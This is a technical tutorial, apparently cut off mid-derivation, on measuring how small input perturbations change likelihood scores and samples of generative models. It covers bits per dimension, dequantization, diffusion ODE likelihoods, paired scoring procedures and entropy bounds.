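# Testing likelihood-based generative models for sensitivity to small input perturbations

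## Likelihood scores and small perturbations

A likelihood model is a generative model that learns to give high probability to its training data. It can score a new input, such as a photograph, sentence or recording, by computing the input's likelihood or a bound on it. Language models are likelihood models, as are the diffusion models behind many image generators. Generative adversarial networks also generate images, but they are not likelihood models. They produce samples without defining an explicit density (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025), so they have no likelihood score to test.

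A small perturbation can change the probability that a likelihood-based model assigns to an input, or it can change what the model generates. For example, raising or lowering every colour value in a photograph by one step out of 256 makes no visible difference, but it may reduce the probability the model assigns to the photograph by an enormous factor. Perturbing a single word, pixel or half-finished image during generation may change the finished sample. A sensitivity test measures one of these effects under a controlled perturbation and compares it with what a correct model would do.

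### From a probability to bits per dimension

Take a greyscale image of only four pixels, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and suppose that a model gives this exact image a probability of 1/256. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of that probability: 8 bits with a base-2 logarithm, or about 5.55 nats with a natural one. A lower NLL means that the image is more probable under the model. Dividing the 8 bits by the number of input values gives bits per dimension, here 8/4 = 2. *Towards foundational LiDAR world models with efficient latent flow matching* (2025), a paper on models of laser-scanner data, does the conversion in one step:

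$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\ln p(x)}{D \ln 2}$$

where D is the number of values and ln 2 turns nats into bits. It pays to check what D counts. In the LiDAR paper it is the size of a compressed internal representation, so the resulting figure does not compare with one computed on raw measurements.

*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) compares models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values each. A model that has learned nothing and gives all 256 possible levels of a colour value equal probability scores 8.00 bits per dimension. The paper's best network scored 3.00. The paper interprets this score as the number of bits that a compression program built on the model would need for each colour value, apart from a small overhead.

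Bits per dimension is an image's total negative log-likelihood in bits divided by its number of dimensions, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. This division makes changes look smaller than they are. At 3.00 bits per dimension, the total is 9,216 bits. A rise of 0.01 bits per dimension adds 30.7 bits to the total, making the image about 1.8 billion times less probable. Bits per dimension is useful for comparing images of different sizes, while the total shows how much the likelihood of a single image changed. A test report should state which of the two it gives.

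### Probability and density

Pixel values and words are discrete. A model of discrete data assigns probabilities that sum to one over all possible inputs, so no input can have a probability above one, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is never below zero.

A model of continuous data has a density instead, which is probability per unit of volume. Any single point has probability zero, but the density at a point can exceed one. If a quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1, its density there is 10 and its NLL is −3.32 bits. Densities also depend on units. Dividing all pixel values by 256, to bring them into the range from 0 to 1, lowers the NLL by exactly 8 bits per dimension without improving the model. People loosely call both probabilities and densities "likelihood", and a surprising difference between scores before and after a perturbation may only reflect a mismatch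 of scales.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) warned in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that a density model scored on whole-number data can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods, even on test data, by concentrating its density in ever narrower spikes at the whole numbers. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) describes the same failure. The usual remedy is dequantization, which adds noise smaller than one pixel step before scoring. The spikes can make a sensitivity test misleading, because moving an input by a fraction of a step takes it off the spike and its score collapses for a reason that has little to do with how well the model has captured images.

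### How four families of model compute the score

Autoregressive models, language models among them, take the input apart into a sequence and predict each element from those before it. The chain rule of probability turns the predictions into an exact score:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In the four-pixel image, the model might give the successive pixels probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/256. If the second pixel is raised by one, the model might give the new value a probability of only 1/64. The third prediction, which takes the second pixel as input, might also fall from 1/8 to 1/16. The product is then 1/8,192, and the score rises from 2 to 3.25 bits per dimension. This change to one pixel affects two factors, and in a longer sequence it can affect every factor that follows.

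The networks of van den Oord and colleagues work pixel by pixel, and within each pixel from red to green to blue. They treat the 256 possible values as separate categories, so the network has to learn from the data that 51 and 52 are neighbours. Van den Oord and colleagues also noticed that 0 and 255 often get much higher probability than other values because they occur more often. A shift from 255 to 254 can therefore lower the likelihood much more than a shift from 120 to 121. Text has no neighbouring values, so a tester has to decide separately what counts as a small change.

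Normalizing flows pass the input through an invertible function f to a point in a space where the density is simple, usually a bell curve. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact log-density:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \log \left| \det J_f(x) \right|$$

The first term is the simple density at the point where the input lands. The second measures how much f stretches space around the input, through the determinant of its matrix of derivatives J. In the earlier example, f(x) = 10x stretches the interval from 0 to 0.1 onto the interval from 0 to 1, where the density is 1, and the tenfold stretch makes the density 10. In practice, the stretching term can dominate the score. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that the scores of CIFAR-10 images under Glow, a well-known flow, had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the stretching term and 0.5880 with the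 simple density. This finding is about differences between images, but it suggests checking the stretching term first when a perturbation changes an image's score under a flow.

Variational autoencoders assume that a hidden code z, drawn from a simple distribution, gave rise to the input. The exact probability of the input is an integral over all possible codes, which is out of reach for a neural network of any complexity. A second network, the encoder q, therefore proposes plausible codes for the given input, and the model reports the evidence lower bound:

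$$\log p(x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards codes from which the model can reconstruct the input. The second penalizes codes that stray from the simple distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood equals the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution of codes and the correct distribution of codes given x. A drop in the bound after a perturbation could therefore mean that the input became less likely under the model or that the encoder does a worse job on unfamiliar noise, and the bound alone is not enough to determine which.

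Diffusion models add noise to the data in many small steps and train a network to undo it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* treats them as relatives of the variational autoencoder in which a fixed noising process takes the place of the encoder, and they have an evidence lower bound of the same type. They also offer another route, the probability-flow ODE, a deterministic differential equation that carries data to noise and back. Each point x moves with a velocity v that depends on the time t and on the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, which the network estimates. (Diffusion papers call this gradient "the score", an unfortunate clash with the score of an input.) Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives the likelihood that follows:

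$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(x(T)) + \int_0^T \operatorname{div} v(x(t), t)\, dt$$

The calculation starts at the input, x(0) = x, and runs the equation forward to time T, when the input has become noise x(T). It then adds the log-density of that noise to the accumulated divergence of v (div v), the rate at which neighbouring points spread apart. This is the flow formula with the stretching summed over time.

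*Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) describes this route as giving a tighter bound than the variational one, but the result is not exact. Lu notes that the network only approximates the gradient, the solver only approximates the path, and programs usually estimate the divergence instead of computing it in full. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) likewise calls the connection to likelihood "typically only approximate". This route is also slow. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Li and Kluger, 2022) reports that it takes hundreds to thousands of passes through the network for each input.

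So the same trained diffusion model can return two different likelihood scores for one image. Lu and colleagues argue generally for distinguishing the trained network from the density estimator built on it. The distinction is useful in sensitivity testing because each result applies to a particular combination of network and estimator.

### Four kinds of small perturbation

Random noise is the easiest change to apply. The tester draws it without looking at the model and averages the results over many inputs. In Li and Kluger's one-bit noise test, each whole-number value goes up or down by one with a set probability. Some rise in NLL is legitimate because the noise increases the data's entropy, which is the lowest average NLL any model could reach.

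Ordinary processing, such as resizing, compression, a change of file format or a crop that is off by a pixel, can shift a model's score even though nobody intends it as a test. Van den Oord and colleagues got 3.86 bits per dimension on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, against 3.00 on CIFAR-10 images of the same size. They attributed the difference partly to ImageNet's greater variety and partly to how the images were shrunk, which had probably left the CIFAR-10 images blurrier and their neighbouring pixels easier to predict. They did not measure the two causes separately, but they considered the second important enough to publish their shrunken images for others to use.

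Worst-case changes are the product of a search. Within a fixed size limit ε, an optimizer looks for the change δ that moves the score most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left| \log p(x+\delta) - \log p(x) \right|$$

A perturbation chosen to do harm can change the log-density far more than any random noise found in testing. Suppose the log-density is linear and equally steep in each of 3,072 input values. If each value moves up or down by one at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is about 55 times the slope (the square root of 3,072). If every value moves in the harmful direction, the change is 3,072 times the slope. Real models are not linear, but this example shows why passing a test with random noise is weak evidence that a model can withstand an opponent who chooses the noise.

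A tester can disturb a model's internal states without changing the original input, by altering a word or pixel that the model has already generated, a partly denoised image, or a value inside the network. Rounding error also disturbs internal states. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, so two machines may return slightly different scores for an identical file.

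Calling a perturbation "small" requires a measure of size, and the common measures don't match how people judge changes to an image. Theis and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 image patches by a few pixels, which hardly altered their appearance. Shifting one example image by two pixels was enough to change its nearest neighbour in the training set, as measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences). A limit on Euclidean distance would exclude such a shift but allow noise that a viewer could find more objectionable.

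### Whether the score moves and whether the sample moves

One can test the score by comparing log p on the original and perturbed inputs, with the model held fixed. Testing generation also requires fixing the sampler's random numbers, because otherwise the samples would differ even without a perturbation. One then perturbs the input or an intermediate state and compares the finished samples.

A model can score well on likelihood and still produce mostly bad samples. Theis and colleagues discuss a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from a good model and 99% from white noise. The log-likelihood it assigns to any image is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than the good model's. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, a difference that few published tables would show.

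A small perturbation can change a model's output while barely changing its likelihood scores. Suppose a language model always picks the most probable next word, and the top two candidates have probabilities of 0.3001 and 0.3000. A rounding difference in the fourth decimal place barely changes the score of either continuation, but it can reverse the choice, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different word.

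In autoregressive models, the score's sensitivity to small perturbations is plausibly linked to poor samples, because the conditional probabilities that make up the score also drive the sampling. Li and Kluger argue that one slightly wrong pixel shifts the predictions for later pixels and makes further mistakes more likely, so sensitivity to tiny changes can explain why these models often drift into nonsensical images. Their noise test alone does not establish this, because it perturbs finished photographs rather than samples in progress. They expect diffusion models to cope better because each step can revise the whole image, whereas an autoregressive model writes each element once and cannot change it later.

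### What depends on the answers

Anomaly detection relies on the likelihood score alone, flagging inputs that are improbable under the model, so an imperceptible change that moves the score can carry an input across the threshold in either direction. Small perturbations can also change which of two datasets scores higher. Lu and colleagues confirmed the known oddity that Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. They then reversed the order by adding slight random noise to the house numbers. The worst-case search is the relevant test where someone might tamper with the input on purpose.

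The score differences used to compare models are often small. The three main designs of van den Oord and colleagues scored 3.14, 3.07 and 3.00 on CIFAR-10, so a perturbation that changes one score by a tenth of a bit has a larger effect than the gap between adjacent models in the ranking. The way scores are computed also affects comparisons. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that continuous-density models are at a disadvantage when compared with models that fit discrete data directly, because the likelihood reported for continuous-density models on pixels with added noise is only a lower bound on their discrete likelihood.

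Reproducible generation needs a stable sampler. A laboratory recreating a published image, or an auditor rerunning a conversation, starts from the same model, prompt and random numbers and hopes to get the same output on different hardware. A stable average NLL does not show that they will. The only direct test is to disturb the computation and compare the finished outputs.

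## Computing the score so that a change can be trusted

A sensitivity test subtracts one score from another, so any other difference between the two calculations also affects the result. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same trained diffusion model scored 2.75 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test images with one kind of dequantization noise and 2.61 with another. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap of 0.14 bits per dimension comes to about 430 bits per image. A tester who used the first kind of noise for clean images and the second for perturbed ones could conclude that the perturbation had made the images far more probable.

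Before adding any noise, the tester should fix and record the trained weights, data preparation, dequantization noise and the evaluator's numerical settings. "The trained weights" can be ambiguous because diffusion projects often keep both the raw weights and a running average of them over training. Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, found that the two sets of weights for one atmospheric model generated tropical cyclones at different rates.

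Autoregressive models of whole-number data need few of the techniques below, and scoring the same input twice gives the same result apart from rounding error. Flows on images need dequantization, and a failed inversion can also spoil their scores. Diffusion models have the most settings to control.

### Dequantization step by step

A density model can score a whole-number image if each pixel value has an interval of its own. The value 120, for example, gets the interval from 119.5 to 120.5, and its probability is the density integrated over that interval. For an image of D values, the interval becomes a D-dimensional cube:

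$$P(x) = \int_{\text{cube}} p(x+u)\,du$$

Nobody can compute this integral directly in 3,072 dimensions. The evaluator instead draws noise u from some distribution q inside the cube and computes a lower bound:

$$\log P(x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q(u \mid x)}\left[\log p(x+u) - \log q(u \mid x)\right]$$

The second term corrects for the choice of noise. With uniform noise, it is a constant that depends on the units. Zheng and colleagues scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so one pixel step is 1/128 and the correction is 7 bits per dimension. Leaving it out would make the reported NLL 7 bits per dimension too low.

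The choice of noise can affect how close the bound is to the true NLL. Suppose the density is 0.6 over the left half of a pixel's interval and 0.2 over the right half. The true probability is 0.4, an NLL of 1.32 bits. Uniform noise lands in each half equally often and gives a bound of 1.53 bits. Noise that lands in the left half three times out of four, in proportion to the density, gives a bound equal to the true NLL.

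Variational dequantization tries to find such well-placed noise by training a second network to propose it for each image. Zheng and colleagues avoid this method because it requires extra training and the second network is hard to train to its optimum. In a sensitivity test, the second network also receives the perturbed image, and if its proposals are worse there, the score will fall for that reason alone.

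Truncated-normal dequantization needs no extra training. Even the cleanest images a diffusion model trains on contain a little Gaussian noise, and Zheng and colleagues draw the dequantization noise from nearly the same distribution, truncated at the edges of each pixel's interval. The standard deviation is about a sixth of a pixel step, so the edges lie three standard deviations out and truncation removes almost nothing. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 steps and often falls near the edges, where the training noise rarely reached. Zheng and colleagues attribute the worse result with uniform noise to this mismatch between the inputs the model scores and those it was trained on.

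A later experiment supports their explanation. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) compared several noise shapes scaled to equal variance, using the same kind of noise in training and evaluation. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise scored 2.53 bits per dimension, only 0.03 worse than Gaussian noise at 2.50. This gap is only loosely comparable with the earlier one of 0.14, because the later experiment used different models and a different bound.

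The gap also varies from model to model. Zheng and colleagues trained two models on each dataset, with different schedules for mixing image and noise. The table gives each model's final score in bits per dimension, computed with one noise sample per image and with 20.

| Dataset and noise schedule | Uniform, 1 sample | Uniform, 20 samples | Truncated-normal, 1 sample | Truncated-normal, 20 samples |
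|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, variance-preserving | 2.74 | 2.71 | 2.60 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-path | 2.81 | 2.78 | 2.60 | 2.56 |
| ImageNet-32, variance-preserving | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.45 | 3.43 |
| ImageNet-32, straight-path | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.47 | 3.44 |

With one sample, switching from uniform to truncated-normal noise lowers the score by 0.07 to 0.21 bits, so no standard correction can convert one score into the other. The switch also affects which CIFAR-10 model scores better. With uniform noise, the variance-preserving model is ahead by 0.07 bits. With truncated-normal noise, the two models tie when one sample is used, and the other model is ahead by 0.01 bits when 20 samples are used.

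Using the same evaluator for clean and perturbed images cancels any offset they share. Zheng and colleagues did not score perturbed images, so their results don't show how large that shared offset is. A tester can check this by running the whole test under both kinds of noise.

### Start time, solver and trace estimator

In principle, the probability-flow ODE starts from noiseless data, but the calculation breaks down there because images with whole-number pixel values occupy isolated points. Lu gives the related example that the KL divergence between a distribution concentrated at a single point and a copy shifted by any nonzero distance is infinite. The gradient that the network has to estimate also grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. Evaluators therefore start at a small positive noise level.

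The right start time depends on the dequantization noise. Zheng and colleagues found that the start time they used for truncated-normal noise gave bad likelihoods with uniform noise, so they tuned a separate one on the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images. For the variance-preserving model, the tuned start time corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 pixel steps, close to the 0.29 of uniform noise. The uniform-noise scores in the table already use this tuned start time. Changing the dequantization noise without retuning the start time would produce a larger gap than the table shows.

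A solver takes the image from the starting level to noise in a finite number of steps. An adaptive solver shortens its steps wherever its estimated error exceeds a set tolerance, so it may take different steps for a clean image and its perturbed copy. The tolerance limits the estimated error at each step but doesn't directly limit the error in the final score.

Manshausen and colleagues avoided adaptive steps when they needed an accurate difference between two log-likelihoods. They steered their climate model towards states with a cyclone near Miami, then scored each generated state under the steered and unsteered versions to find how much the steering had raised its probability. Because errors from the finite steps can depend on whether the solver runs from noise to data or from data to noise, they ran both calculations from data to noise on the same fixed steps. The same precaution applies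 to a sensitivity test, although it compares two inputs under one model rather than two models on one input.

At each step, the evaluator also estimates the divergence, a sum of one derivative for each input value, usually with random probe vectors. If J is the matrix of derivatives and e a random probe, the estimate is

$$\operatorname{div} v \approx e^{\top} J e$$

and its average over many probes equals the true divergence. Take a two-dimensional case in which J has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and 0.5 in the other two places. The true divergence is 3. The probe (1, 1) gives 4, and the probe (1, −1) gives 2. If the evaluator used the first probe for an image and the second for an identical copy, it would report a difference of 2 where there is none. Using the same probe for both would give the correct difference, zero.

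Manshausen and colleagues tested these settings by rescoring 500 saved states with different numbers of steps and probes. Too few steps in the noise range where the steering acted biased the average difference. More probes reduced the spread, with diminishing returns above three. The reference was their most compute-intensive setting, so the experiment measures agreement with that setting and can't detect an error common to all of them.

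Numerical problems can be much easier to notice. When Manshausen and colleagues applied the steering at every noise level instead of in a narrow range, the standard deviation of the log-likelihood difference rose from about 3 nats to 131. The resulting estimate of the cyclone's probability was 1.33, which is impossible, and one of the 704 states dominated it. They suspect that steering at low noise levels destabilized the calculated path.

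### When the score is a bound

As with the variational autoencoder's bound, a perturbation can change the true NLL, the gap between it and the reported figure, or both:

$$\Delta_{\text{reported}} = \Delta_{\text{true NLL}} + \Delta_{\text{gap}}$$

In the single-pixel example, suppose a perturbation moves the pixel to the next whole number, where the density is a flat 0.4 across the interval. The true probability is still 0.4, so the true NLL stays at 1.32 bits, but the bound with uniform noise falls from 1.53 to 1.32. The reported score would improve by 0.21 bits only because the gap between the bound and the true NLL closed.

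Importance weighting narrows the gap by drawing K noise samples and averaging before taking the logarithm:

$$\log P(x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x+u_k)}{q(u_k \mid x)}\right]$$

With two uniform samples, the original pixel's bound improves from 1.53 to 1.43 bits, and it approaches 1.32 as the number of samples K grows. Zheng and colleagues found that going from one sample to 20 lowered the NLL by 0.02 to 0.04 bits per dimension, or roughly 60 to 120 bits per image. In a sensitivity test, one can compute the difference in NLL between clean and perturbed inputs with 1, 5 and 20 samples. If the difference keeps shrinking, part of it probably came from the gap between the bound and the true NLL. A steady difference is encouraging, but in thousands of dimensions even 20 samples may leave much of that gap.

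With importance weighting, a noisy divergence estimate in the probability-flow ODE can push the result above the true log-likelihood. Averaging the estimated log-densities directly would let their random errors average out, but the formula above exponentiates them first, which gives upward errors more weight than downward ones. Averaging several probes for each noise sample reduces this bias.

The gap can be far larger than 0.04 bits. Shen and colleagues report 3.53 bits per dimension on ImageNet-32 under the evidence lower bound and about 3.00 under their own bound, a difference of about 1,600 bits per image. They attribute the difference to the evidence lower bound's assumption that pixels are independent given the slightly noisy image. The difference grew when they raised the model's starting noise. Their bound leaves out a remainder that vanishes only as the starting noise approaches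 zero, so some of the difference may be error in the 3.00 figure. They varied the noise inside the method and did not perturb the test images, but a gap that grows with noise is still a reason for caution in a test that adds noise.

### Two datasets called ImageNet-32

Zheng and colleagues' variance-preserving model scored 3.43 bits per dimension on one version of ImageNet-32 and 3.70 on another, a difference of 0.27 bits per dimension, or about 830 bits per image. The first version uses anti-aliasing, which smooths a photograph before shrinking it so that fine detail does not turn into jagged false patterns. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels easier to predict, an effect that van den Oord and colleagues had suspected in CIFAR-10.

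These scores come from two separately trained networks, each tested on a different dataset. Zheng and colleagues used a batch size of 128 for the main training run on the newer version and 512 on the older one, so the 0.27 bits may include some effect of training. The figure does not measure how much one fixed model's score would change on the other version's files.

The name "ImageNet-32" is not enough to identify the data. Zheng and colleagues list a score of 3.48 for an earlier model, Stochastic Interpolants, on the newer version of the dataset, while Shen and colleagues label the same score as a result on the older one. A test record should identify the exact files and describe the resizing method, the software and the conversion to whole numbers. The tester should add the perturbation after the resizing and conversion, because resizing a perturbed photograph would average away some of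 the noise.

### A scoring procedure

Pairing each clean input with its own perturbed copy makes small changes easier to detect. If A and B are the scores of the two copies, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(B-A) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

Suppose the evaluator's randomness gives each score a standard deviation of 10 bits. With independent random numbers, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 14 bits. If shared random numbers give the two errors a correlation of 0.95, that standard deviation falls to about 3 bits. The following procedure therefore uses shared random numbers.

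1. Save the weights, the clean inputs and the perturbed copies, so that every later run scores the same files.
2. Score the clean inputs at least five times with different random seeds. Record the spread for each input and for the average. Zheng and colleagues repeated their single-sample evaluation five times to steady the divergence estimate.
3. Subtract one clean run from another. The result is what the test reports when there is no perturbation, and a real effect has to stand out from it.
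4. Score each clean input and its perturbed copy with the same dequantization noise, probe vectors and solver steps, and subtract within the pair. Saving the random arrays is safer than setting a seed, because two runs that take different numbers of steps can draw different random numbers from the same seed.
5. Repeat the paired scoring with new seeds and average the differences for each input. If the perturbation is itself random, draw several versions of it too.
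6. Compute a 95% interval for the average change by bootstrapping: resample the inputs with replacement many times, recompute the average each time and take the middle 95% of the results. Resample whole pairs, and keep all repeats of an input together.
7. Run a subset again with more solver steps, more probes and more importance samples. Repetition with new seeds can't reveal a bias that affects every run, but finer settings may. If the average change moves by more than the width of its interval, refine the settings and score the full set again.
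8. Report the average change in bits per dimension and in total bits per input, with the interval and all the settings.

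## How far a correct model's score should fall

After computing the average change in NLL, the tester has to judge whether it is too large. Random noise usually raises the entropy of the data, and with it the lowest average NLL any model can reach, so zero change is the wrong standard for this kind of perturbation.

### The entropy bound

Let X be a clean image and N the noise, both made up of whole numbers. The entropy H(X) is also the average number of bits that an ideal compression program would need to store a clean image. Storing the image and independent noise separately takes H(X) + H(N) bits. Anyone who has both can add them together, so storing the noisy image cannot take more:

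$$H(X+N) \ \le\ H(X,N) \ =\ H(X)+H(N)$$

A perfect model of the noisy images has an average NLL of H(X+N), where X is the clean image and N is the noise. This entropy is at most H(X) + H(N). If the noise is independent of the image, the entropy is also at least H(X), because someone who knew N would still need H(X) bits to learn the image. Independent noise can therefore justify a rise in average NLL of between zero and H(N). Clipping the noisy values to the range from 0 to 255 doesn't change the upper limit, because the clipped image still depends only on X and N.

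In the one-bit noise test, each value changes with probability π, and a step up is as likely as a step down. The entropy of the noise, per value, is

$$H(N) = -(1-\pi)\log_2(1-\pi) - \pi\log_2\frac{\pi}{2}$$

At π = 0.5 this is 1.5 bits. At π = 1 it is 1 bit, because every value changes and only the direction is uncertain. The bound on the rise is therefore lower at π = 1, even though the noise has twice the variance.

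How much of the allowance a perfect model would use depends on the data. Suppose a pixel value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. Noise at π = 1 turns these values into −1, 1, 9 or 11, and the entropy rises by the full bit. If all 256 levels are equally likely, the entropy starts at 8 bits and can rise to at most 8.01, because the noisy value has only 258 possible levels. Photographs fall somewhere between these extremes.

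Nobody knows the exact entropy of photographs, but it cannot exceed a model's average NLL on clean images. Adding H(N) to that NLL therefore gives an upper bound on the average NLL of a perfect model of the noisy images. Van den Oord and colleagues' best network scores 3.00 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so the bound at π = 1 is 4.00. A model with a worse clean score gets a higher bound and can pass more easily, so the clean and noisy scores should be reported together.

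### Entropy and mismatch

The average NLL of noisy images under a model splits exactly into the entropy of those images and the KL divergence from their distribution to the model's:

$$L_{\text{noisy}} = H(X+N) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{X+N}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}})$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) derives this identity for clean data scored with the probability-flow ODE, and calls the KL divergence the mismatch term. Combined with the entropy bound, the identity gives a lower limit that a tester can compute:

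$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{X+N}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}) \ \ge\ L_{\text{noisy}} - L_{\text{clean}} - H(N)$$

Suppose the NLL rises from 3.00 to 4.60 bits per dimension under noise with an entropy of 1 bit. The noise's entropy can account for at most 1 bit of the 1.60-bit rise, so at least 0.60 bits are mismatch. If the scores come from an evidence lower bound, some of the 0.60 bits may instead come from a wider gap between the bound and the true NLL.

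Training a second model of the same design on noisy images can often give a closer estimate. The second model's average NLL on new noisy images cannot fall below H(X+N), so the amount by which the first model's average NLL on those images exceeds the second's is also a lower limit on the first model's mismatch.

A model can be right about clean data and still have a large mismatch with noisy data. Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, trained flows on 5-bit images, which have 32 levels per colour value instead of 256. Stored on the usual scale, such an image might contain only multiples of 8. One-bit noise at π = 1 turns every multiple of 8 into a number that never occurs in the clean data. A perfect model of the clean images gives such numbers a probability of zero, so its NLL on the noisy images is infinite and it fails the entropy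 bound, even though a perfect model of the noisy images needs exactly 1 extra bit per value.

The bound holds for discrete data only. In the earlier example of a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the entropy is −3.32 bits. Adding independent noise with the same spread cannot lower the entropy, yet the sum of the two entropies is −6.64 bits. For densities there is a useful limit in the other direction, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, apply to Gaussian noise of variance s² in D dimensions:

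$$H(X+N) \ \ge\ \frac{D}{2}\log_2\!\left(2^{2H(X)/D} + 2\pi e s^2\right)$$

No density model can have an average NLL on the noisy data below the right-hand side. The lower the entropy of the clean data, the more the NLL must rise.

### The Gaussian case

The split between entropy and mismatch has a simple formula when the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution. Centre the data on zero and choose axes along which they are uncorrelated, with variance λᵢ along axis i. The NLL in nats is

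$$-\ln p(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{x_i^2}{\lambda_i} + \text{constant}$$

Now add independent noise nᵢ with mean zero and variance s² along every axis. Each xᵢ² becomes xᵢ² + 2xᵢnᵢ + nᵢ². The middle term averages to zero and the last to s², so the average rise is

$$\Delta_{\text{clean model}} = \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{1}{\lambda_i}$$

Only the variance of the noise matters here, not its shape. If the noise is also Gaussian, a model refitted to the noisy data has variances λᵢ + s², and the rise in entropy is

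$$\Delta_{\text{refitted}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\lambda_i}\right)$$

Suppose half of the directions have a standard deviation of 10, the other half have 0.5, and the noise has a variance of 1. The inverse variances are 0.01 and 4, which average 2.005. The original model's expected NLL rises by half of that average, 1.0025 nats or about 1.45 bits per dimension. The refitted model's NLL rises by only 0.58 bits, and the remaining 0.86 bits are due to mismatch. In the table, the wide half always has a standard deviation of 10, and only the other half's standard deviation changes. All rises are in bits per dimension.

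| Standard deviation of the other half | Rise for the clean model | Rise for a refitted model | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 36.07 | 1.67 | 34.40 |

The same noise lowers the clean model's score about 5,000 times as much in the last row as in the first, even though the model is exactly right about the clean data in both. As the variance along a direction shrinks, the mismatch grows roughly in proportion to the inverse variance, while the entropy grows only with the logarithm of the inverse variance.

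In an image of 3,072 values, the rise of 1.45 bits per dimension adds up to about 4,440 bits. With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of this rise across images is about 200 bits, so practically every image scores worse. The slope of the log-density contributes to this variation but not to the average rise, because steps up and down the slope cancel on average. The average rise comes from the curvature, which for a Gaussian is the inverse variance.

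Slope and curvature are nevertheless linked. Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, use the fact that, averaged over the data, the curvature of the log-density equals its squared slope. For a smooth density and small enough noise, the average rise in NLL is therefore about half the noise variance times the mean squared length of the gradient. If a correct model's log-density is steep, random noise will raise its NLL a lot on average. A search for the worst perturbation would concentrate its changes in the narrow directions and could raise the NLL even more.

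### Why flat regions give steep scores

Narrow directions are common in photographs because neighbouring pixels are so alike. If two neighbours each have a standard deviation of 50 levels and their correlation is 0.999, the variance is 4,997.5 along the axis on which both brighten together, but only 2.5 along the perpendicular axis, on which one brightens as the other darkens. Noise of variance 1 adds 0.0001 nats to the average NLL through the first axis and 0.2 nats through the second. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels are even more alike, so the same noise raises the NLL more.

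Smooth images also tend to start with a high likelihood. *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023) found that PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10, gave smooth images higher probability than cluttered ones. A density confined to a narrow range must be high inside that range and drop quickly outside it.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to output the log-density of a 64 × 64 greyscale ImageNet photograph directly, then scored 50,000 test images. The log-densities spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension, or about 11.4 bits. Images of small objects on blank backgrounds scored highest, and dense textures scored lowest. To check the values, they trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images and found that both gave nearly the same log-density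 to each image. The values are therefore unlikely to be an accident of the training sample, although the two networks could share a bias.

Guth and colleagues then estimated how many dimensions the data occupy around each image. They add Gaussian noise of variance t to an image x and let the best possible denoiser produce an estimate x̂. If the data near x lie on a flat surface, the denoiser can remove the noise perpendicular to the surface, but it cannot tell noise along the surface from a genuine difference between images. The error that remains therefore counts the directions along the surface:

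$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2\right]$$

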